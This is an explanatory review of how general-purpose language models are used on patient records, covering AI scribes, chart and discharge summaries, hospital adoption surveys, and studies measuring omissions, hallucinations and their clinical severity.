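# Using general-purpose language models on patient records: errors, oversight and testing before clinical use

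## What happens when a general-purpose language model is given a patient's record?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and the same model can then draft letters, write software, translate or answer questions. Researchers call such a model a foundation model or a general-purpose model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this type.

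Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, hospitals and clinics have begun to give general-purpose language models text from the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's notes, results, medicines, letters and orders. The models draft visit notes, summarise long histories, write discharge summaries and answer staff questions about a patient. Developers had to train earlier medical AI, such as software that predicts sepsis, on examples of its one task. A general-purpose model doesn't need this training, so a hospital can start using one within days, without ever measuring how well it performs on the hospital's own patients' records.

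### What a record contains

A patient's record contains structured entries and free text. Structured entries are codes and numbers in fixed fields, such as a diagnosis code, a dose or a blood result. Free text is everything that clinicians write in words. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* gives examples of both from British general practice. One doctor enters a code for a referral to a psychiatrist for older people, and another types "Rev 4 w ?refer pyscho ger" (misspelling in the original), which means roughly "review in four weeks, consider referring to psychogeriatrics".

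Codes are easier to search, count and bill from, but clinicians still prefer words. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* lists several reasons: finding the right code takes effort, the choices may be too narrow, and sometimes no code fits. Clinicians can also use words to record their reasoning. In an example from *Multimodal data for predictive medicine*, a table can show that a patient's blood pressure fell, but the doctor's suspicion that septic shock caused the fall normally appears only in a note. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* considered the coded list of a patient's problems inaccurate and incomplete, so they ignored it and relied on free text, which gave them little reason to keep the list up to date.

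The share of record data that is unstructured is uncertain. Many papers put it at 80%, but *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* traces that figure to data about businesses. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the volume of notes available to staff when a patient arrives at an emergency department. The median, as given in the journal's *Correction to* the article (2024), is 58,662 words, with the middle half of visits between 12,615 and 162,775. At 250 words a minute, the median takes almost four hours to read. Software that can process free text directly and return half a page is therefore appealing.

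### From the request to the signed note

In an invented consultation, a woman of 58 tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for a month. She stopped taking ramipril, her blood pressure tablet, ten days ago because of the cough, which is now easing. She also says she is allergic to penicillin. The doctor measures her blood pressure, does not listen to her chest, prescribes losartan 50 milligrams once a day in place of the ramipril, and asks for a kidney blood test in two weeks. An AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is running on the doctor's phone.

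Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes what such a product does next. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech recognition software converts the numbers into a transcript and tries to label who spoke. Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it, so a mistake in the transcript carries into later stages. If the software labels the doctor's question "any fever?" as the patient's speech, it can become a complaint of fever. Speech recognition can also get numbers wrong. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, report a test on orthodontic dictation in which one speech recogniser turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes.

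A chart summary is a short account of a patient's history, drawn from many documents rather than from a transcribed conversation. Software first selects documents from the record, perhaps every note from the past year, or the discharge letters and the latest results. The model cannot use anything that this selection leaves out.

In both routes, the software then places the transcript or the documents in the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. It also adds a prompt, a set of instructions that the supplier or the hospital has usually written in advance, such as to write a note under certain headings, keep it short and use only facts from the transcript. Some scribes also add extracts from the existing record.

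The model then splits all this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them into numbers. From these it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the draft has reached "Started losartan". The model might assign "50" a probability of 0.93 and "25" a probability of 0.04, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the draft and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. If c stands for the prompt and the patient's text, and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the draft, then:

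P(draft | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The patient's text affects the model's output only by making some continuations more likely than others. Unless a developer has added a separate check, the model doesn't look up the dose or compare the finished sentence with the transcript of the visit. The training text also affects which continuations are likely. Notes about a cough very often include a line about the lungs, so such a line is likely even after a visit in which nobody listened to the patient's lungs.

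The doctor receives the draft, corrects it and signs it. O'Kane and colleagues describe this as the doctor moving from author to editor, and the doctor remains responsible for the note. Some products write the approved note straight into the record, while others require the doctor to copy and paste it. The same recording can also be used to produce a referral or a letter to the patient.

Once the doctor signs the draft, it becomes an ordinary part of the record, which later doctors and models will use. If the note wrongly gives the losartan dose as 15 milligrams and the doctor misses the error, a chart summary produced a year later may repeat it, and anyone who checks that summary against the record will find that the two agree. O'Kane and colleagues also worry about the length of the notes. Scribes tend to produce longer ones, which make chart summaries more attractive, and each summary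 is another chance to lose or distort a detail.

### Prompting, retrieval and further training

The example did not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its predictions. Giving a model instructions and the patient's data, with no task-specific training or worked examples, is called zero-shot use. A hospital can add a few worked examples to the prompt, which sometimes improves the format of the output but does not change the weights.

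Retrieval also does not change the model's weights. Suppose a nurse asks whether the patient has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. Software searches the record and copies the best-matching passages into the context window, and the model answers from them. This lets a system handle records too long to process whole, but if the search misses an allergy, the answer will omit it.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, using examples from a field or a task. A developer might take several thousand transcripts, pair each with a note that a clinician has approved, and adjust the model until its drafts resemble the approved notes. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* that this needs comparatively little data because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has already taught the model general patterns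 of language, and fine-tuning only has to adapt them.

Developers can also pretrain a model on clinical text from the start, but a model labelled "clinical" may have been trained on a narrow range of notes. Wornow and colleagues reviewed 84 models built for record data before March 2023, 50 of them language models. Almost all the language models trained on clinical text had used a single database, MIMIC-III, which holds about two million notes written between 2001 and 2012 in the intensive care unit of one hospital. These notes include none from family doctors. Whether further training reduces errors has to be tested for each model and task.

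### The main uses, and how common they are

Staff use general-purpose models on records in six main ways:

- AI scribes, as in the example above.
- Chart summaries, for instance for a nurse taking over a shift or a doctor receiving a patient from another hospital.
- Discharge summaries, which tell the patient and the next doctor what happened during a hospital stay.
- Replies to patients' messages. The model drafts an answer to a question that a patient has sent through the hospital's website or app, and a clinician edits and sends it.
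- Data extraction, meaning that the model pulls defined facts out of notes, such as billing codes or the stage of a tumour.
- Chat tools into which staff paste notes or type questions. The US veterans' health system provides such tools to its staff; elsewhere many clinicians simply open ChatGPT.

The best figures for hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals collected between April and October 2025. It found that 77% used generative AI, which includes language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% used generative AI integrated with the record in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so use of these integrated tools roughly doubled in a year.

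Two surveys from early 2026 asked individual clinicians about AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 British general practitioners (GPs), of whom 52% used generative AI in clinical practice.

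| Use | US hospitals, 2025: Richwine and colleagues | US physicians, 2026: AMA | UK GPs, 2026: Blease and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (AI scribes) | 28% (with billing codes and charts) | 21% during the visit, 16% afterwards |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handoff, 26% for transfers of care | 28% | 6% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) | – |
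| Replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% | – |
| Billing codes from the chart | 45% | – | – |
| Letters | – | – | 27% |

The GP figures are shares of all respondents, not only of those who use AI. The columns are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 73% of hospitals and 28% of physicians is probably real. A hospital counts as a user if any part of it uses the tool. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives the AMA's headline rate of use as 81%, but the survey's breakdown shows that 72% use at least one application and 9% are unsure what their practice offers.

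*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) estimated that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. The estimate includes every hospital whose parent organisation had a product in place or on the way. British estimates differ widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* found 14% of GPs using a scribe in August 2025, while *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found 40% among 598 GPs. Weighting the second sample raised its figure to 43%, so an unusual mix of respondents does not obviously explain the gap. Perhaps a survey about scribes attracted doctors who already had one. Respondents to the second survey named 34 products, and current users had most often chosen theirs because a colleague recommended it.

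### What the buyer does not know

Most hospitals that use generative AI get it from outside suppliers. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of these hospitals had tools from third-party developers, 61% from the company that supplies their record system and 29% from their own staff, with many using several sources. They suspect that the tools built by hospital staff are mostly commercial models with locally written prompts.

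Commercial suppliers often do not disclose which model their product runs on, or whether anyone has fine-tuned it. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying software as frequently proprietary, opaque and subject to continuous change. Even researchers who test these products may have little to report about the model. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* covers two commercial scribes and identifies the model behind one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but mentions only that the other supports Spanish. The error rate of a product of unknown make-up therefore cannot be used as an estimate for an untuned model, or vice versa. To interpret a study's results, readers need to know whether it tested a general-purpose model steered by prompts alone, a tuned model, or a product whose make-up only the supplier knows.

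This matters for assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of a conventional medical model produce some of that evidence while building it. They have to decide what the model is for, collect examples with known right answers, train on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. The test score may overstate the model's performance, but it gives them a measure of that performance on a defined task.

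A general-purpose model used without adaptation comes with none of this. Nobody needed to collect training examples for the task, so nobody set any aside for testing. Its developer may never have stated a clinical purpose, and without one it is hard to decide what a test should measure. Even when a product has a stated purpose, people may use it for other things. Among the current scribe users who described their practice to Derksen and colleagues, about 9% also used the scribe for help with clinical decisions such as possible diagnoses. The supplier also has not tested the model on this hospital's records, with their local abbreviations, templates and mix of patients.

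Language models have passed medical licensing exams, but those exams don't test whether a model can find the relevant facts in a record of tens of thousands of words, because the questions supply them. Tests on public clinical datasets are closer to the job but still don't show that a model is worth deploying. Wornow and colleagues argue that high precision at picking out terms in 2,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-III gives a hospital no compelling reason to deploy a model. In the United States, health care facilities themselves have to test AI scribes, as Biro and colleagues pointed out in early 2025. The hospitals best prepared to do that testing may have been slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, hospitals with robust local evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI the following year than to be using it already.

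### Four kinds of error

Biro and colleagues sorted errors in scribes' notes into four classes. Clinicians who tested an AI tool for handoffs to intensive care adopted the same four in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*. The examples below come from the invented consultation about the cough.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The output leaves out a clinically relevant fact from the source | The note does not mention the penicillin allergy |
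| Addition, or hallucination | The output contains a statement that the source does not support | The note records "lungs clear", though the doctor never listened to the chest |
| Wrong output | The output covers a real item but gets it wrong | The note gives the losartan dose as 15 milligrams, not 50 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The detail is correct but does not belong where it stands | The planned kidney test appears under "Results", as if the laboratory had already done it |

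The boundaries between these types of error are loose. The record of the consultation does not support a dose of 15 milligrams either, so many researchers would call that a hallucination too. O'Kane and colleagues, summarising research on scribes outside dentistry, divide errors into just two classes, hallucinations and omissions. Under that scheme, the cough note contains one omission and two hallucinations, and the misplaced kidney test does not clearly fit either class.

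## How often are the resulting documents wrong?

Physicians at one Californian health system found an error in about a third of the notes that an AI scribe drafted for them. Reviewers at another found at least one error in two thirds of the emergency department summaries that GPT-4 wrote. Omissions are usually the most common error. Far fewer documents contain an error that could seriously harm a patient.

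Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Suppose the note about the cough has 30 sentences and "lungs clear" is the only error. The error rate is about 3% if they count sentences, but 100% if they count notes.

### Notes from consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe their study as the largest manual check of model-written clinical notes to date. They ran transcripts of 25 mock GP consultations through a language model 18 times each, changing the prompts and processing steps between rounds. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes, with two assigned to compare each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) as hallucinations, and found that 1,712 of the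 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) contained clinically relevant information that the notes left out.

The same results look worse when counted by note. The average note had 29 sentences, 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. If the hallucinations were spread randomly across notes, about a third of notes would contain at least one. The 3.45% omission rate also makes omissions look rarer than they are, because it is a share of everything said in the consultation, much of which doesn't belong in a note.

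These averages combine good and bad set-ups. In one round, the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. Hallucinations rose to 54, from 9 in an earlier round on the same 25 consultations, and omissions rose from 138 to 235. A different prompt, which asked for important negatives such as "no fever", a fixed format for medicines and a statement about allergies, brought omissions down to 84. The authors have ties to a vendor and were refining their own system, so the version they would deploy presumably makes fewer errors than the average of all 18 rounds.

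Mock consultations may be easier for an AI scribe to follow than real ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians tried a commercial scribe of unknown design in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them, each from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe misused something that was actually discussed, for instance by listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the rated notes.

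Doctors identified these errors from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Checking the drafts against the recordings might well have revealed more. The doctors had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the rated notes may not represent the other 95% of drafts.

Products also differ. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Draper, Cox and colleagues played recordings of the same eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes (*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, 2025). The make-up of these products is also unknown. Every product made errors when checked against a human-validated transcript, and 83.8% of all errors were omissions. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products. Typical omissions were family history, smoking habits and details of medicines.

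Errors also varied by consultation, from a median of none in notes on a headache to five in notes on a skin rash. The doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan in the headache recording, but was unsure and wanted more tests in the rash recording. Four of the seven products added a diagnosis that the doctor had not made, all in a consultation about prostate symptoms. The added diagnosis was usually benign enlargement of the prostate, a likely cause of such symptoms and so easy for a tired reader to accept.

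### Summaries and answers from existing records

A chart summary may have to cover years of notes in a paragraph, so the model has more material to choose from and must omit more of it. Much of the evidence on this task is about GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, although some hospital products kept using those models well after better ones appeared.

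In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested the chart summary tool in Epic's record system at the University of California, San Diego. In August and September 2024, the tool still used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with one fixed prompt. Ten physicians tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. The most common type of comment was praise (71 instances). The physicians also reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. Another 27 comments concerned the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together, which in one case left room for only two notes.

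In one of the five cases of erroneous information, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "severe". According to the physician's comment, the summary called it moderate. Severe stenosis often leads to valve replacement, while moderate stenosis is usually monitored, so the error could delay an operation. The physicians wrote down what stood out to them, and nobody compared all 147 summaries with their sources, so the counts are not error rates.

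Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both June 2023 versions, to summarize a single note for each of 100 patients sent home from the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The notes had a median length of about 800 words, much less than most chart summaries have to cover. The only adaptation was a short prompt telling the models not to add information. Two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary, section by section.

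GPT-4 left out relevant information in 47% of summaries, hallucinated in 42% and contradicted the note in 10%. One third of its summaries had no errors. GPT-3.5 did worse, with omissions in 50%, hallucinations in 64% and inaccuracies in 36%, and only a tenth of its summaries had no errors. GPT-4 most often omitted physical examination findings, and it invented follow-up plans, such as appointments with specialists.

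The study's design partly explains the hallucination rate. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes to protect privacy, and this process also removed some clinical words. In 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, the model filled such a gap with a guess, such as "headache" where the note had a blank. Working records do not have these gaps, but they do have illegible abbreviations and unfinished sentences, which may also lead models to guess.

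Answers to questions about a patient are easier to mark than summaries because each question has a right answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients whom a Finnish hospital region had screened or treated for breast cancer. The models received each patient's whole record instead of passages selected by a search. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, and the weakest answered 50.4% correctly.

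An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers from the best model that an automatic grader had marked as wrong. Fifteen were correct, 15 contained errors of no clinical importance, and 48, or 2.9% of all the model's answers, contained clinically significant errors. Three quarters of the confirmed errors were significant, a much higher share than in studies of notes, probably because the questions concerned facts that determine cancer treatment, such as the type of tumour and its hormone receptors.

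The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 2.9%. The oncologist reviewed only the answers that the grader had rejected, so any wrong answer that the grader accepted was not counted. The prompts also listed the permitted answers, whereas clinicians typing their own questions would not list them. A high average can hide poor accuracy on a particular question. Accuracy in identifying whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the models.

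### Newer models

Hallucinations appear to have become much rarer in newer models, while omissions remain common. Williams and colleagues found early signs of this when the same reviewers checked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of the same notes. The share of summaries with hallucinations was a third lower for GPT-4, but the share with omissions was almost the same.

Stanford's hospital tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real patients between August and October 2025. Each night, a program used the model to draft a "hospital course", the narrative part of a discharge summary, from all the signed physician notes. It produced 384 drafts for 11 physicians, who gave feedback on 100. They reported omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, and the physicians judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential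 for harm even if left unedited. However, most drafts received no feedback, and physicians may have been more likely to comment on some kinds of draft than on others.

The omission rate in particular may be a large underestimate. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had the same model write hospital-course summaries for 25 patients. They then used software to find sentences in the notes that a clinician would probably have included but the draft did not cover. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each patient. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting those that at least one of them confirmed.

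The prompts and patients differed from those in the pilot, but the method of checking probably explains more of the gap. A physician reading a draft about a patient they know has to think of what is missing. The clinicians in the later study had a list, with a short explanation of each item's place in the patient's history. The list may also have led them to judge too many items worth including, since a sentence can look important on its own and still not belong in a short summary. The true rate is hard to determine because competent doctors can disagree about what a summary should contain.

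Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, tried to avoid this problem by inventing the patients. They built 1,268 fictional records from medical exam questions, which gave them an answer key for every diagnosis and finding. Physicians who tried to tell these records from real ones were right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. They tested ten models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1, on 200 of the patients. The models almost never hallucinated, but in summaries even the best one missed roughly half of the relevant findings.

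They scored the models with F1, a standard measure that combines precision, the share of a model's items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key holds 20 findings and a model lists ten, eight of them on the key, its precision is 0.8 (eight of ten), its recall is 0.4 (eight of 20) and its F1, which combines the two, is 0.53. The best models scored about 0.5 on summaries. When the task was to list a patient's diagnoses across several visits, the best model reached 0.73, with errors on serious diagnoses counting for more. Seven physicians who did the same task on a matched subset averaged about the same, and the best of them reached 0.89.

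"Half of the relevant findings" here means half of those on the key. The key for one patient with three hospital visits lists 20 findings, and a sensible doctor writing a short summary might leave out several of them, so the low score doesn't prove that the summaries were unsafe. It does suggest that models that now rarely invent information still have difficulty choosing what to include.

### Comparison with human authors

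Doctors also forget things, mishear patients and write down findings that they did not check. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged at least one error and four omissions. Their model averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, which compares well, but different reviewers produced the human figures under different rules. A fairer test would give people and software the same source and have the same reviewers judge both sets of notes without knowing who wrote them.

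Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI and physician notes based on the same recordings of 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. The AI notes came from a commercial scribe made by Suki, which uses its own models and fine-tuned third-party ones. The physicians who wrote the other notes had not met the patients. Two blinded reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

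The reviewers nevertheless preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. They considered the AI notes more thorough and better organised, but wordier and slightly less accurate. Some of the authors work for Suki, and the study excluded recordings with very poor sound. One physician wrote all the comparison notes in each of the five specialties, so the human figure also rests on few people.

A larger set of products did much worse in a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues for the US veterans' health system. They gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 blinded raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient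 dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the widest gap at 23 points on a 50-point scale. The gap was smaller for a chest pain visit, where the clinicians scored 42.2 and the scribes 34.8.

Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician describes two with accented speech, one with background noise and one in which both speakers wore masks. The study does not disclose the vendors, so a hospital can't tell whether its own scribe was among the 11. The scores measure overall quality, so nobody can convert them into a number of errors.

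*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the opposite on overall quality. Across 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, the AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The sample was small, but the type of human note may matter more to the difference between the studies. These clinicians had written their notes in everyday practice, whereas Reddy's were writing for a study. AI notes may well be better than those a doctor writes in a rush, but worse than those written carefully. Human notes scored higher on accuracy in both studies and in the one by Palm and colleagues, although the gap in the 18-pair study was only 0.17 points out of five.

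For work from existing records, the most informative comparison comes from UCSF. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo, with prompts alone, wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes of the stay, and the researchers took the physician's version from the record. Two hospital doctors checked both versions of each against the notes without knowing which was which. These are the average numbers of errors per narrative:

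| Type of error | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The difference in hallucinations between the model and the physicians is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor who has treated the patient knows things that are not in the notes. Most of the model's extra errors were omissions, which fits the reviewers' opinion that its narratives were more concise and less comprehensive. The reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's and the physicians' narratives about equally.

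GPT-4 performed closer to the doctors' level in a study of British general practice. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues had seven GPs invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. A GP and GPT-4 then each summarised every record in about 100 words, following the same instructions. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the GPs'. They gave the GPs' summaries a slightly higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, but thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important. GPT-4's main weakness was including superfluous information. Raters agreed that a summary had none in 92% of ratings for the GPs and 41% for GPT-4.

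The omission results may differ from UCSF's because the source text was shorter. Ten short consultations fit easily into a model's context window and contain few facts that a summary would have to leave out. The blinding also largely failed, because the raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time. They were the same seven GPs who had written the records and the human summaries.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who revised hospital courses for 100 admissions changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. Edits include changes of style, so the percentages are a better measure of how much work a draft needs than of how often it is wrong. In an older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, however,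 physicians' notes scored higher for correctness, at 4.90 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for the model's. Overall, readers often rate model-written documents about as good as human ones, but checks against the source still tend to find fewer factual errors in the human ones.

### How serious the errors are

Researchers usually grade an error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. These studies did not follow patients to see whether harm occurred, so their severity figures are doctors' informed guesses.

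A hallucination is more likely to be serious than an omission. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and found that 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were major. In Draper and colleagues' test of seven scribes, four doctors rated each error from 1 to 5, where 4 meant it could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment and 5 meant it could be fatal. The average rating was 4 or more for 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions.

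However, omissions are so much more common that they made up most of the serious errors in both studies. Asgari and colleagues counted 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, and omissions accounted for 60% of the high-severity errors that Draper and colleagues recorded. A hospital that looks only for invented facts will therefore miss many of the serious errors. In the pilot at Davis, by contrast, physicians reported nine serious hallucinations and seven serious omissions, but they were working from memory and may have missed some omissions.

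The pilot also shows how subjective these grades are. Physicians each used their own judgment to rate potential harm from 0 to 5, and another doctor could easily have ranked the errors differently. A note that wrongly put a patient on methadone, an opioid, received a 3. One that included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, received a 4, and one that omitted a CT scan discussed during the visit received a 5.

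Few errors in the emergency department summaries were serious. One physician scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Two were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The third, which scored 6, was a hallucination in a redacted passage, where GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

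In the UCSF discharge study, which used the same scale, the model's errors and the physicians' had about the same potential for harm on average (1.35 and 1.34), but the model made more of them. Reviewers therefore gave its narratives a higher overall score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36, though both are below the score for mild distress or inconvenience. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, at the top of the scale.

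The table sets the rate of errors beside the rate of serious ones. "Prompted" means a general-purpose model steered by prompts alone.

| Study | System | Documents and reviewers | Errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Prompted model | 450 consultation notes, two doctors each | 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note | 0.2 and 0.6 per note (could change diagnosis or treatment) |
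| Taylor and colleagues | Product of unknown make-up, 2024 | 356 visit notes, each rated by the patient's own physician | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% | 5.3% of notes (4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5) |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven products of unknown make-up, 2024–25 | 56 consultation notes, four doctors for severity | Median of one to six omissions per note, depending on the product | 5.3% of omissions, 18.8% of hallucinations (4 or more on a scale of 1 to 5) |
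| Williams and colleagues | Prompted GPT-4, June 2023 version | 100 emergency summaries, two doctors each | Omissions in 47%, hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% | Three errors in 100 summaries (4 or more on a scale of 0 to 7) |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Prompted GPT-4 Turbo | 100 discharge narratives, two doctors each | 2.9 per narrative (physicians: 1.8) | Six errors in 100 narratives (physicians: five), same scale |
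| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 1,664 answers, automatic grader and one oncologist | 3.8% of answers, after the oncologist's review | 2.9% of answers (clinically significant) |
| Stanford University | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 100 hospital courses, treating physicians | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% | One draft likely to cause moderate harm |

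The figures in the last column use very different thresholds. Asgari and colleagues found about 0.8 major errors per note, while the physicians at Davis found a serious error in about one note in 19. Different definitions probably explain much of that gap, since many omissions could change a patient's treatment without putting the patient in serious danger.

Even a low rate produces many serious errors when a hospital uses the software for most visits. In the sample of 356 notes, 19 (5.3%) had a potentially serious error. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be between about 3% and 8%. If 5.3% held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, the scribe produced about 400 such notes in two months, or roughly 13 for each physician to catch.

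## Why do published error rates differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The studies test different systems and count errors differently, and the counting method can affect the rate more than the system does. In an experiment from August 2026, the share of notes found to have at least one error rose from 28% to 97% when researchers changed only the reviewer's instructions.

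### From sentences to notes

The figure of 1.47% is the share of note sentences that doctors marked as hallucinations in the study by Asgari and colleagues. A doctor about to sign a note needs a different number, the chance that this note contains an error. If each of a note's n sentences has the same probability p of being a hallucination, and the sentences are independent of each other, then:

P(at least one hallucination) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

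If a note contains 30 statements and each has an independent 1.47% chance of being wrong, the chance that the note contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 1.5% per statement and 36% per note.

Errors in different sentences are probably not independent, though, because one cause often produces several errors. If the software gets a patient's sex wrong, every later "she" is wrong too, and a noisy recording can cause errors throughout a section. At a rate of 1.47%, a 30-sentence note has 0.44 hallucinations on average. If hallucinations always occurred in groups of three, at most 15% of notes would contain any. The true share of notes with hallucinations is probably somewhat below the 36% expected if errors were independent.

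Some studies count errors against a list of key facts rather than per sentence or per note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial scribes and a free one, all of unknown design, on recordings of 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts listed the key facts for each visit, and on average 26.3% of these were missing from the notes or wrong. This rate cannot be compared directly with Asgari and colleagues' much lower omission rate of 3.45%, which was a share of all the sentences spoken, not only of the facts that experts considered important.

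Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had already used the same visits and lists to test ChatGPT-4 with a one-line prompt. They reported 23.6 errors per case. The matching figure from Anderson and colleagues is 16.4. The shared visits and lists make this one of the few reasonably fair comparisons between studies.

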